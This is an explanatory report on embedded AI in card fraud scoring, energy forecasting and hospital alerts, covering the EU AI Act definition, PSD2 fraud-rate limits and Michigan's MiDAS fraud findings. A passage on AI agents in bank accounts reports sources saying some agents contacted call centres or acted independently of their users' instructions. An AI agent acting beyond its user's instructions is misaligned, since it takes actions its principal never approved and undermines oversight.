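# Everyday AI in fraud detection, energy management and decision support: failures, assurance and oversight

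## What embedded AI is and why it goes unnoticed

An embedded AI component is a statistical or machine-learned part of a larger product or process, such as a card payment system, the control software of a power grid or a hospital's patient records system. Users do not open it as a separate tool, as they would a chatbot. The component takes data that the surrounding software already holds, produces a number, a label or a suggestion, and passes the result on. The methods range from new to decades old.

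A shopper visiting another city taps her card to pay for shoes, and the payment is declined even though she has enough money in her account. Software between the shop and her bank compared the payment with her earlier ones and with past frauds, and gave it a fraud score, an estimate of how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The score was too high, but she assumes that the terminal is broken.

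A grid operator uses an hourly curve of tomorrow's electricity demand to decide how much spare generation to hold ready. A model estimates the curve from weather forecasts and past consumption, but on the control room screen it appears next to measured values and looks much like them.

A nurse opens a patient's record to enter a temperature, and a box appears warning of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The warning is based on a risk estimate calculated from the patient's pulse, age and laboratory results. The nurse has closed four of these warnings since the morning, and three of those patients turned out to be fine.

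### What the components do

Most embedded components classify, forecast, optimise or recommend. Classifying means putting a case into a category, or scoring how strongly it belongs there, as with the shopper's payment. Forecasting means estimating a quantity that nobody can measure yet. Optimising means searching for the best plan or setting within given limits, such as which power stations to start, and when, to meet tomorrow's demand at the lowest cost. Recommending means proposing an action to a person. One product often chains several of these functions. For example, a grid operator's software may feed the demand forecast into an optimiser and show the resulting plan as a recommendation.

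An output has no effect until something turns it into an action, often a threshold, which is the level at which the system acts or raises an alert. If a bank blocks every payment with a fraud score above 0.8, it blocks a payment that scores 0.83. If it raises the threshold to 0.9, the same payment goes through, although the model has not changed. A rule can also combine the score with other facts, so that a score above 0.6 on a purchase of more than 500 euros sends the cardholder a request to confirm. When a person reads the output and decides, the software is decision support.

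An organisation can turn software that supports decisions into software that makes them by changing one setting. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025) give the example of recruitment software that proposes a candidate to hire. The proposal is a recommendation if people evaluate it, but a decision if the software applies it automatically.

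### The basic terms

Suppose that 2 payments in every 1,000 are fraudulent. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are what the system is meant to detect, is then 0.2%. The shopper with the shoes is a false positive, a legitimate or healthy case that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that the system flagged correctly. If a bank blocks 100 payments and 20 of them were fraudulent, its precision is 20%. In medicine, precision is called positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system catches. If 50 patients on a ward have sepsis and an alert fires for 40 of them, its sensitivity is 80%.

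Precision usually falls as sensitivity rises. A lower threshold catches more frauds but also stops more honest customers. The base rate matters just as much, because when frauds are very rare, even a small error rate among honest payments can produce more false positives than there are frauds. A vendor who quotes only a product's sensitivity therefore tells the buyer very little about how many of its alarms will be false.

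Other terms concern what happens after installation. Drift is a change in the world after training that makes a model's outputs less accurate. For example, a demand forecast built before rooftop solar panels became common in a suburb will overestimate how much power the suburb draws from the grid at noon. A fallback is the simpler method or manual procedure that takes over when a component fails or someone switches it off, such as using the demand curve from the same day last week. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, as when a claims officer confirms every fraud flag within ten seconds. Assurance is the evidence and checks, before and during use, that justify relying on a system. For example, a hospital might run a sepsis alert for three months and compare its results with doctors' diagnoses before any nurse sees them.

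All of this is harder to ask for when people do not know a model is there. An operator who mistakes a forecast for a measurement has no reason to ask when anyone last tested the model.

### What surveys show about recognition

Gallup and Telescope ran a nationally representative web survey of nearly 4,000 US adults between 26 November and 4 December 2024 (Gallup, 2025). The survey defined AI broadly, as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence". Maese reports in *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* that 36% of respondents said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past seven days, 50% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Gallup then asked about six kinds of product: voice assistants, navigation, weather forecasts, social media, streaming and online shopping. In the same week, 99% had used at least one of them and 83%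 had used at least four.

The headline figure, that 64% of Americans use AI without realising it, combines people who answered no with those who were unsure. It also depends on Gallup's judgement that all six kinds of product contain AI, though someone could reasonably regard a weather forecast as physics. Gallup describes Telescope, the sponsor, as working for the responsible advancement of technology, while Jones (2025), in *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps*, calls it an AI investor. Telescope's interest does not make the counts wrong, and some of the detail is hard to explain away. Half of the people who answered no had used five or six of the listed products that week, and 35% of those who answered no had used a voice assistant such as Alexa or Siri, which is among the most visible forms of AI in the home.

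A newer survey suggests that people now most often associate the word "AI" with chatbots. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and asked, for the first time, what technology comes to mind first when they think of AI. Chatbots led with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%) and generative AI or large language models (6%). No category for fraud checks, forecasts or medical alerts reached the 3% that Pew required for its chart. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48%.

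Still, the public has some awareness of AI beyond chatbots. In the Pew survey, 36% believed that they interact with AI at least several times a day, and another 30% said about once a day or several times a week. Only about half of adults use chatbots at all, so at least roughly 17% think they interact with AI several times a week or more but don't use a chatbot, and must have other kinds of AI in mind. An earlier Pew survey that Brookings cites in *How are Americans using AI?* found a similar gap, with 57% reporting that they interacted with AI at least several times a week and only 33% having ever used a chatbot.

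Pew asked for impressions and did not check them against what people used, so its figures cannot replace Gallup's. Gallup's list consists of products that people open themselves. People do not have to open anything for a card check or a hospital alert to reach them, and they presumably recognize the AI in these less often. Neither survey measured this or asked grid operators or nurses what they know about the software they work with.

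### The legal definition of an AI system

Whether the software is labelled AI makes no difference to the shopper at the till, but it can matter a good deal to her bank, because the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. Software outside the definition cannot count as high-risk, the category that carries most of the Act's duties. Even among systems that meet the definition, the European Commission expects the vast majority to face no requirements under the Act.

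Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. To meet explicit or implicit objectives, it infers from its input how to produce outputs (predictions, content, recommendations or decisions) that can affect physical or virtual environments.

Most of these elements exclude very little. All software runs on machines. The Commission considers a system autonomous enough even if a person enters its inputs by hand, provided that it generates the output itself. Adaptation is optional because the article uses the word "may", so a model that engineers freeze at installation can still qualify. Whether software counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on whether it can infer. It can acquire that capacity through machine learning or through logic- and knowledge-based methods, as in an expert system in which engineers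 have encoded specialists' knowledge. Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, excludes systems that run solely on rules people wrote for automatic execution.

The Commission approved its guidelines on the definition in draft on 6 February 2025 and adopted the final text on 29 July. They place four groups of software outside:

- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions and involves no learning at any stage, like a database query for everyone who bought a certain product last month.
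- Classical heuristics are rules of thumb in code. The Commission's example is a chess program that rates positions without having learned from data.
- Simple prediction systems perform no better than a basic statistical rule, such as taking last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.
- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation use a learned model to speed up or approximate an established calculation. The Commission mentions the allocation of satellite bandwidth, and also weather simulations in which machine learning stands in for the physics of clouds.

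Gallup counted weather forecasts as AI, and they were the most widely used product on its list, at 87%. But a forecast from the kind of simulation that the Commission describes would fall outside the European definition.

### Same job, different side

Whether a tool counts as AI depends on its method, so two tools with the same purpose can be classified differently. The Commission lists software that estimates energy consumption from smart meters, weather forecasts and consumer behaviour as an example of AI. A spreadsheet that forecasts next Tuesday's demand by averaging the last four Tuesdays does the same job, but it is a simple prediction system and doesn't count as AI. An operator in the control room might see almost the same demand curve from either tool.

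Hospital alerts are harder to classify. An alert that fires whenever temperature and pulse both pass limits a doctor set looks like a system of human-made rules, and therefore like ordinary software. But the Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, and those also consist of knowledge that doctors supplied. The same guidelines also mention certain "non-AI medical device expert systems". The difference is supposed to be whether the software reasons from the encoded knowledge or only executes it, which is a subtle distinction when the software is a short list of rules.

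The hardest case is logistic regression, a statistical method that banks have used for a long time. It turns facts about a case into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

The x's are facts about a payment, such as its amount or its distance from the cardholder's home, and the b's are weights. To fit the model, an analyst takes past payments that people have labelled fraudulent or legitimate, and a computer finds the weights that best match those labels. Anyone can then see from the weights how much each fact raises or lowers the probability.

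Suppose two banks fit fraud models to the same labelled payments, one with a neural network and the other with logistic regression. The Commission's examples of AI include fraud detection systems trained on labelled transaction data, which covers both models. But it also lists "linear or logistic regression methods" among the established techniques in the optimisation group, which seems to exclude the second bank's model. Whether logistic regression counts as AI matters a great deal, and more in lending than in fraud detection. According to the European Banking Federation's *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), credit scores rest predominantly on traditional techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees.

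The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaigning organisation, reads the exclusion narrowly. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), it argues that regression is excluded only when it is used to make another calculation run better. The guidelines distinguish such tuning from adjustments to a system's decision-making model, and on ICCL's reading a regression that helps decide who receives a public benefit falls into the second category. ICCL also objects to the Commission's suggestion that long-established use is a sign of basic data processing. The test in Recital 12 is whether a system learns, reasons or models, which does not depend on the age of the technique.

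German banks and insurers take the opposite view in the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026). They argue that a stand-alone regression has a fixed structure, gives reproducible results and shows openly what each variable contributes, and that independent validators already review it. But they accept that the same formula can form part of an AI system when it sits at the end of a pipeline that regularly retrains it and generates new variables from the data. This could matter particularly for fraud scores, because banks have to retrain them to keep up with fraudsters' changing methods.

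ICCL seems to have the better case on the wording of the Act. Article 3(1) does not require a system to be opaque, and the Commission treats adaptation as optional, so the banks' main criteria come from outside the definition. Their point about existing validation bears on whether the law ought to cover such models, not on whether it does. But ICCL's reading makes it hard to explain why the Commission mentioned regression. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, reported that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression in credit scoring had delayed the guidelines. After that dispute, the drafters are very unlikely to have named the method by accident.

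The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the meaning of the article. In April 2026 the German Banking Industry Committee said there were indications that the Commission's AI Office might extend the definition to common statistical methods. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026, did not change the wording, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, refers companies back to the 2025 guidelines for the meaning of "AI system".

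## Scoring card payments for fraud

A fraud model does the same job whether or not it legally counts as AI, and it has to do it in the second or two that the customer waits. European authorities publish detailed figures on the fraud that gets past these checks, but not on the honest customers whose payments banks decline.

### From the tap to the answer

When the shopper taps her card to buy the shoes, the terminal sends a request for approval, called an authorisation request, through the shop's bank and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued her card. The request contains the card number, the amount, the time, codes for the shop, its line of business and its country, and whether the terminal read a chip or a tap. It usually doesn't list what she is buying. In an online purchase, the seller's payment company also has the buyer's internet address, her delivery address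 and details of her device.

The bank's software compares the request with the card's history, because a payment of 180 euros in Lyon is routine for one cardholder and odd for another. From this comparison it calculates features, which are the x's in a formula like the logistic regression above. One feature, which the industry calls velocity, is the number of payments in the last hour or day. Another is the amount divided by the customer's usual amount. A third compares the distance from her last payment with the time since then, which exposes two taps 400 kilometres apart within half an hour. For online payments, the software also checks whether the same device has used the card before. Each of these signals can have an innocent cause, such as a holiday, Christmas shopping or a new phone.

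The model turns the features into a score. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) describes two commercial systems. Banks use Visa's Advanced Authorization, which combines neural networks with gradient-boosted decision trees (a long series of small flow charts, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones) and takes less than 100 milliseconds. Stripe, which processes payments for online sellers, includes a system called Radar in its payment software. Sellers can add rules to Radar's score, such as blocking payments above a risk level they choose. Several companies can therefore score the same payment, and more than one of them can block it.

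The bank then applies its rules and approves the payment, declines it, or asks the customer to prove who she is, for example with a fingerprint in the bank's app. Some rules override the score. A bank will refuse a card its owner has reported stolen, however ordinary the purchase looks. The bank sends its answer back as a short code, and the terminal typically shows "declined" without a reason, which is why the shopper blamed the terminal.

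### How often a flag is right

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent payments and 0.5% of the legitimate ones, and the bank stops every flagged payment.

| | Stopped | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Good | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 800 / 5,795, or about 14%. For every fraud it stops, the bank declines about six honest payments, although the model correctly clears 99.5% of all honest payments. To make half of its flags correct while still catching 800 frauds, the bank would have to cut the error rate on honest payments from 0.5% to 0.08%.

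A base rate of 0.1% is more than six times the actual rate of fraud on cards issued in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), which the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank based on reports from payment providers, people made about 111 billion payments with these cards in 2024, and 17.06 million were fraudulent. That is 0.015%, or roughly one in 6,500. The value of card fraud grew by 4% from 2023 to 1.3 billion euros, or 0.033% of card spending. Fraud across all means of payment rose by 17% to 4.2 billion euros, mainly because of credit transfers.

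Most fraudulent card payments are remote, meaning that they are made over the internet or another distance channel. Remote payments made up 18% of card payments in 2024 but about 83% of the fraudulent ones. About 0.068% of remote payments were fraudulent, compared with 0.003% of payments made in person.

If the base rate were 0.015%, the model in the example would catch 120 frauds per million payments and stop 4,999 legitimate ones, for a precision of 2.3%. The official figures count only payments that went through, so they leave out the frauds that banks stopped. If banks stop 80% of attempted frauds, the 0.015% is the fifth that got through, and the base rate among attempted payments is about 0.075%. That makes 0.1% a reasonable round number for card payments as a whole, though it is probably too low for online payments and too high for payments at a bakery.

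### Where to set the threshold

A precision of 14% sounds terrible, but it may be exactly what the bank should want. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, C the cost of blocking a good payment, and L the loss from letting a fraud through. Blocking does harm only if the payment is good, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Approving does harm only if the payment is fraudulent, so its expected cost is pL. The bank should block when approving would cost more:

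pL > (1 − p)C

pL + pC > C

p > C / (C + L)

With C = 5 and L = 100, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%. The bank should block a payment even if it is 95% likely to be honest, because a missed fraud costs twenty times as much as a wrong block. In the example, approving every payment would cost 1,000 × 100 = 100,000. With the model, the 200 missed frauds cost 20,000 and the 4,995 wrong blocks cost 24,975, for a total of 44,975. The bank saves more than half, although most of the payments it blocks are honest.

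The loss L depends on the size of the payment. If C stays at 5, the threshold is 20% for a purchase of 20 euros, about 6% for one of 76 euros (the average fraudulent card payment in the EEA in 2024), and 0.5% for one of 1,000 euros. A bank that uses one threshold for every amount will be too strict with small payments or too lenient with large ones.

The blocking threshold also depends on who bears the loss. The EBA and ECB found that customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, with shares ranging from 12% to more than 87% across countries. A bank that bears only 62% of the loss and considers only its own costs would block payments above a fraud probability of 7.5% instead of 4.8%. It would therefore approve some risky payments that it would have blocked if it bore the full loss.

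C is much harder to pin down. EU law caps the fee that the card-issuing bank earns on a consumer credit card payment at 0.3%, so on a purchase of 100 euros the bank itself loses at most 30 cents by declining. If it counted nothing else, it would block above a probability of 0.3%. But the shop may lose the sale, and the customer may be standing at a petrol pump with no other card, or may decide to use a competitor's card from now on. If all this adds up to 50 euros, the threshold is 33%. The fraud risk is identical in both calculations, and the difference comes entirely from whose costs the bank includes. (An automated flag can also freeze a whole account, which usually costs the customer far more than a declined purchase.)

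The bank can also challenge a payment instead of approving or blocking it. Suppose a challenge costs 1 in trouble and abandoned purchases when the customer is honest, and stops 90% of frauds. Its expected cost is then (1 − p) + 10p, because one fraud in ten still gets through and costs 100. This is lower than the expected cost of approving when p is above 1/91, about 1.1%, and lower than that of blocking when p is below 4/14, about 29%. The bank should therefore approve below 1.1%, challenge between 1.1% and 29%, and decline above that. Most customers whom the simple rule would turn away can then show that their payment is genuine.

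All of these rules require a calibrated model, meaning one whose scores are true probabilities. Of the payments it scores at 0.05, for example, about five in a hundred should turn out to be fraudulent. Raw scores are often not calibrated, because analysts tend to remove many of the good payments from the training data so that frauds make up a larger share. If they keep every fraud but only one good payment in a hundred, a payment with a true fraud probability of 4.8% will score about 0.83. A bank that read this score as an 83% chance of fraud would set its threshold in the wrong place. Correcting the scores requires reliable labels, which are hard to get.

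### Labels that come late or not at all

For an approved payment, the label that the model later learns from usually depends on whether the customer notices a strange charge on her statement and reports it. The bank then opens a dispute, through which it may recover the money from the shop's bank. The whole process can take weeks. EU law gives the customer up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and until she does, the fraud looks like a legitimate payment in the bank's records.

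The delay makes a model look better than it is. If the bank in the example checks its results after a month, when customers have reported only 80 of the 200 missed frauds, it will calculate a sensitivity of 800/880, or 91%, when the true figure is 80%. The bank could wait until nearly all disputes are in, but a model trained only on payments more than three months old will have had no examples of a trick that fraudsters invented last month.

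Some labels are wrong. People dispute purchases that they made and forgot, or do not want to pay for. Others never notice a small fraudulent charge, such as one of four euros.

Declined payments are harder to classify as fraudulent or legitimate, because no money moves and there is nothing to dispute. A thief whose payment fails won't call the bank, and many honest customers won't either, because they just use another card. The bank knows from its records that it stopped 5,795 payments, but it can't tell that 800 were fraudulent and 4,995 were legitimate.

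This gap carries over into the next version of the model. If analysts leave declined payments out of the training data, the new model is trained on few examples of the frauds the old one was best at stopping, and may start to let them through. If they label every declined payment as fraud, the new model learns to repeat the old one's mistakes, such as treating travel as suspicious because the bank wrongly declined travellers' payments last year.

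A bank can get real labels by approving a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise stop. In the example, a 1% sample is about 58 payments, about 8 of them fraudulent. The frauds cost the bank 800, and it saves 250 on the good payments it no longer blocks, so the net cost is 550 per million payments. The sample is cheap, but 58 payments give only a rough estimate of precision, so the bank would have to pool results over many months or accept a larger sample. Challenges also supply some labels, since a customer who passes one was most likely genuine.

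### Fraudsters adapt

Drift is a problem for most embedded components, but a fraud model, unlike a demand forecast, also faces opponents who are trying to make it fail. Fraudsters test which payments go through and do more of whatever works. The EBA and ECB suspect that criminals try out large volumes of card numbers, keep amounts low to avoid detection, and target payments that are exempt from extra identity checks. In its press release on their report, the EBA (2025) also identified a newer approach, in which fraudsters manipulate the real customer into approving the payment.

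The EBA and ECB's figures on exempt remote card payments show how quickly fraud rates can change. In the second half of 2022, payments to sellers on the customer's trusted list had the highest fraud rate, at 0.19% by value. Two years later, their rate was 0.02%. The rate for recurring payments, such as subscriptions, rose from 0.08% in early 2022 to 0.17% a year later and was still 0.13% at the end of 2024. The causes aren't clear from the figures, and changes in how providers classify payments may explain some of the movement. But a model that used 2022 data to rate payments to trusted sellers as high risk and subscriptions as low risk would have been badly out of date by 2024.

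Manipulation of the customer is even harder for a model to catch, because she uses her own phone in her usual location and passes the challenge. Manipulation accounted for only about 9% of the value of remote card fraud in 2024, but its share of credit transfer fraud rose from 65% to 74% in a year.

### What is known about false declines

The public evidence on wrongly refused payments is poor. The official statistics have no column for honest payments that a bank declined.

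Most of the remaining evidence comes from companies that sell fraud detection. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* repeats two of their claims. Stripe says that Radar reduces the volume of fraudulent charges by more than 50% while also lowering false positives. Visa says that banks using Advanced Authorization have cut fraud losses by up to 40% without making payments more difficult for customers. The paper gives no false-positive rate for either product and doesn't state what each vendor compared its product with. Visa's 40% figure is also for the most successful bank, so the typical reduction could be much lower.

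The vendors' claims could well be true, because a model that distinguishes fraud from honest payments more accurately can catch more fraud while stopping fewer honest customers. But vendors have the same gap in their labels as banks, so a claim about false positives means little unless the vendor explains how it found out which declined payments were good. The random sample described above would be a convincing way to find out.

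### Models trained on billions of payments

Since 2025, several payment firms have published work on large transaction models, which automate part of the work of designing features. They use the Transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Much as a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word in a text, a transaction model learns to predict the next payment in a customer's history, or to fill in details that the developers have hidden. This stage, called pre-training, needs no fraud labels. Developers then adapt the model to fraud detection with a smaller set of labelled payments. Labels are scarce, late and incomplete, which helps explain why the approach appeals to payment firms.

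Visa has described two such models. It trained the first, TREASURE, on six billion card transactions to predict attributes of each cardholder's next one, such as the merchant, according to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow. Yeh and Saini (2025) report in *TREASURE* that the model improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over Visa's production systems. The second model, from Visa Research, can also generate plausible sequences of future payments. *TransactionGPT* (2025) reports that it was significantly better than a strong production model at detecting anomalous transactions.

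Ant International, which handles payments for merchants in Asia and elsewhere through its brand Antom, followed in November 2026. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) presents a model for card-payment risk that combines three kinds of information: the sequence of past payments, features built for a particular line of business, and links between accounts, such as a shared card. When the developers adapted a model trained elsewhere to a new business, it did 34.5% better on the company's business metric than the same design trained from scratch.

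Each firm tested its own model, and outsiders can hardly repeat the tests because the payment data are confidential. The percentages are also easy to misread, because a relative gain of 111% could mean that detection rose from 20% to 42% or from 2% to 4.2%. Abnormal behaviour can be legitimate, such as a customer's spending on a honeymoon. Ant's comparison shows the benefit of reusing an existing model, but a bank deciding whether to replace its current system would need a different test. Visa's comparisons with systems already in use are more informative for that decision, because the older systems had presumably taken years to develop.

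TREASURE also takes in signals from the payment network, including response codes and system flags. These are useful because a run of declined attempts often means someone is testing stolen card numbers. But a response code can also record an earlier model's mistake, so TREASURE may learn some of that model's errors along with its correct judgments.

A larger model doesn't improve results on every task. *CADENCE* summarises results for PRAGMA, a family of models trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. The largest has 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a hundred times as many as the smallest. On one task, predicting whether a subscription payment would recur the next month, the improvement was modest and hardly grew with model size. Fraud detection may benefit more from larger models, but payment firms will have to show this for each task.

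### The EU's fraud-rate limits

The AI Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk rules for credit scoring, so the most concrete European test of fraud detection models comes from payment law. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), providers must normally apply strong customer authentication to electronic payments. This means checking two independent things from among something the customer knows (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint).

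A Commission regulation from 2018 allows exceptions, one of which rewards good fraud detection. A provider may skip authentication for a remote payment if it analyses the risk in real time and finds it low, but only while its own fraud rate is low enough. The limits for remote card payments become stricter as the amount grows:

| Size of payment | Highest fraud rate allowed |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 euros | 0.13% |
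| Up to 250 euros | 0.06% |
| Up to 500 euros | 0.01% |

The exemption isn't available for payments above 500 euros. The provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote card payments over 90 days by the value of all its remote card payments, whether it authenticated them or not. A provider that exceeds a limit for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption for payments of that size until its rate has returned to the permitted level for a quarter. An auditor must also review the method, model and reported rates every year, which overlaps with the independent validation that bank supervisors expect.

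The regulation assures fraud scoring by its outcomes. It lists some warning signs that the risk analysis must consider, such as unusual spending or an abnormal location, but the provider can detect them with a neural network, a regression or a list of rules. A provider that skips authentication is also liable if the payment turns out to be unauthorised, so it has a financial reason to choose carefully.

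Providers used the exemption for about 29% of the remote card payments made without strong authentication in 2024, more than any other exemption. The fraud rate on payments under this exemption was 0.09% by value in the first half of the year and 0.08% in the second, close to the 0.091% for remote card payments overall. Since these payments skipped a check that normally reduces fraud, the risk analysis seems to prevent roughly as much fraud as that check would have. The comparison may somewhat overstate its effect, because the overall rate includes purchases from sellers outside the EEA, where fraud is far more common.

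A provider with the average fraud rate of 0.091% could skip authentication only for payments of up to 100 euros. To skip it for payments of up to 500 euros, the provider would have to cut its fraud rate to about a ninth of that average.

Providers include authenticated payments when they calculate the fraud rate, so a provider that authenticates most of its payments can meet the limit even if its model performs poorly on the few it exempts from authentication. The first calculation may also miss frauds that customers report after the quarter has ended.

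More seriously, the reported fraud rate leaves out the honest customers a bank turns away. In the worked example, 200 frauds get through among 994,205 approved payments. If these were remote payments of equal value, the fraud rate would be 0.02%, which allows exemptions up to 250 euros. If the bank lowers its threshold until the model catches 91% of frauds but also flags 2% of good payments, only 90 frauds get through. The fraud rate falls to 0.009%, and the bank qualifies for exemptions up to 500 euros, but it turns away 19,980 honest customers instead of 4,995.

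Competition limits how often a bank refuses payments, since customers who are often refused will use another card. The exemption also spares many honest people an identity check. But these commercial pressures protect profitable customers better than those with few alternatives. Supervisors could have providers report how many challenged customers prove genuine, and what share of payments in a random approved sample turn out to be legitimate.

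### What the new Payment Services Regulation changes

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a third directive and a directly applicable Payment Services Regulation (PSR), but the PSR is not yet law. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position in late October 2026 and that the European Parliament's economic affairs committee has since backed the PSR by 45 votes to 2. Parliament has provisionally scheduled its plenary vote for 14 December 2026. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the PSR enters into force, probably starting between November 2028 and January 2029.

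Mondaq's *EU reaches compromise on PSD3 and PSR* reports that strong authentication and the exemption for low-risk payments will remain. The three limits from 2018 still apply, but they could change because the EBA has yet to write new technical standards.

The PSR will also make fraud scoring a duty. *What PSD3 and PSR change for fraud prevention* (2026), The Paypers' summary of a webinar with consultants from the firm msg, reports that both the payer's and the payee's provider will have to monitor transactions in real time. One of the consultants, Karl Illing, warned that a provider could meet the legal requirements and still fail to address the fraud it faces. His firm has an interest in the warning because it advises banks on such matters, but the warning is consistent with the EBA and ECB's finding that fraud moves to wherever checks are weakest.

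New refund rules will change the costs that providers weigh. If a fraudster poses as a consumer's bank and tricks her into paying, the bank will have to refund her, provided she reports the fraud promptly to the bank and the police. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that she loses this right if she acted with gross negligence, which the bank has to prove.

For credit transfers, the effect on the threshold could be large. The average fraudulent transfer in 2024 was 2,155 euros, and customers bore about 85% of losses. If a bank pays the other 15%, its loss L is about 323 euros, and with C = 5 it should block payments with a fraud probability above about 1.5%. If it has to refund everything, the threshold falls to 0.23%. A refund right for victims therefore gives banks a reason to block more payments, including honest ones, unless they also give more weight to the cost of wrong blocks.

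### AI agents as bank users

Fraud models rely on customers behaving as they did last month. This fails for a new kind of user, the AI agent. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 22 October, reported that major US banks had detected AI agents operating inside customers' accounts without the banks' permission. In most cases the customer had given the agent her login details and allowed it to act for her, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Mills's unnamed sources also said that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

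Later coverage was less dramatic. Mills told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*) that the agents were not hacking or draining accounts and largely followed their users' instructions. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, objected that most of the activity came from agents that customers had authorised and was not a cyberattack. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms, though Mills's sources said the bank had begun to block third-party agents.

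The scale is uncertain. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* quotes one of the few figures, from Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab. He said his firm was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, a tiny number for a firm of that size. But Schwab can count only the agents it recognises, and one bank executive told Mills that his industry struggles to tell agents apart or to know whether a user has authorised them.

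Mills doesn't discuss fraud models, but they are likely to flag some honest payments made by agents. An agent may log in from a data centre instead of the customer's home, at three in the morning, on a device the bank has never seen, and work through a list of purchases within seconds. The location, time, device and pace would all suggest fraud. If agents made 1% of the honest payments in the worked example and the model flagged 20% of those, the bank would stop about 2,000 more honest payments per million, and precision would fall from 14% to about 10%.

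Retraining the model on agents' payments would reduce these errors, but it would also make the model less suspicious of automated behaviour. Criminals also use automated tools to test stolen card numbers and take over accounts. A model that accepts fast, machine-like activity from an unfamiliar device loses one of its better signals for detecting them. The large transaction models may have the same problem, since they learn to predict a customer's next purchase from histories of human purchases.

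Agents also make it harder to label payments as fraudulent or legitimate. Suppose a customer asks her agent to find a cheap flight, it buys one for the wrong week, and she disputes the charge. No thief was involved and she gave the agent her card, but she never approved this purchase. If the bank labels the payment as fraud, the model learns to flag agents that follow instructions badly, but if the bank labels it as legitimate, the model learns to accept purchases that customers don't want.

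For now, banks are mostly trying to keep AI agents from moving money. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America have restricted outside agents, and most banks allow or are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent view an account but not make payments. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) describes how Meta's agent Muse connects to a customer's account through Plaid, a company that passes bank data to other apps. Schwab is building its own connection, which will let agents retrieve balances but not start transactions.

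Such connections would at least let a bank identify agents and score them separately from people. They would not help when an agent types a card number into a shop's website, because the bank may then receive the same kind of authorisation request as for any other online purchase.

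## Accounts and benefits frozen by automated fraud flags

A wrong fraud flag on an account or benefit claim can cut off all of a person's money for weeks or months, whereas a customer whose card payment is wrongly declined can still use the rest of hers. Michigan's unemployment agency, Bank of America and the UK's tax authority each used fairly simple software that wrongly flagged thousands of people. Most of the harm came from the actions a flag triggered and from how hard people found it to reverse.

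### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with records from employers and other public bodies. Claimants who later sued in federal court said that it also spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. For example, a woman might earn $3,900 in January, lose her job, and truthfully report no earnings when she claims benefits in February. Her wages would average $300 a week over the quarter, so she would seem to have hidden $300 of income in every week of her claim.

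When the records disagreed, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire to answer within about ten days. According to the lawsuits, many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended, and the software could treat a missing reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. Until August 2015, it could issue the finding and the penalty without an employee reviewing the case.

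Government Technology reported that Michigan charged a penalty of four times the disputed amount, the highest rate in the country, and collected it by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds. With repayment added, an alleged overpayment of $1,800 became a debt of $9,000. Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits in 2013 while underemployed, told Northern Express that she simply got a bill in the mail for almost $9,000. She later cleared her name.

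Claimants could appeal to an administrative law judge, but only if they knew about the finding in time. Tens of thousands never appealed. Those who did, and their lawyers, exposed the problem. One of them was Steve Gray, a claimants' advocate whom a new governor put in charge of the agency in 2019, according to Bridge Michigan. The agency never fully explained the errors, and its officials would neither confirm nor deny that data had been transferred incorrectly from the old mainframe to MiDAS.

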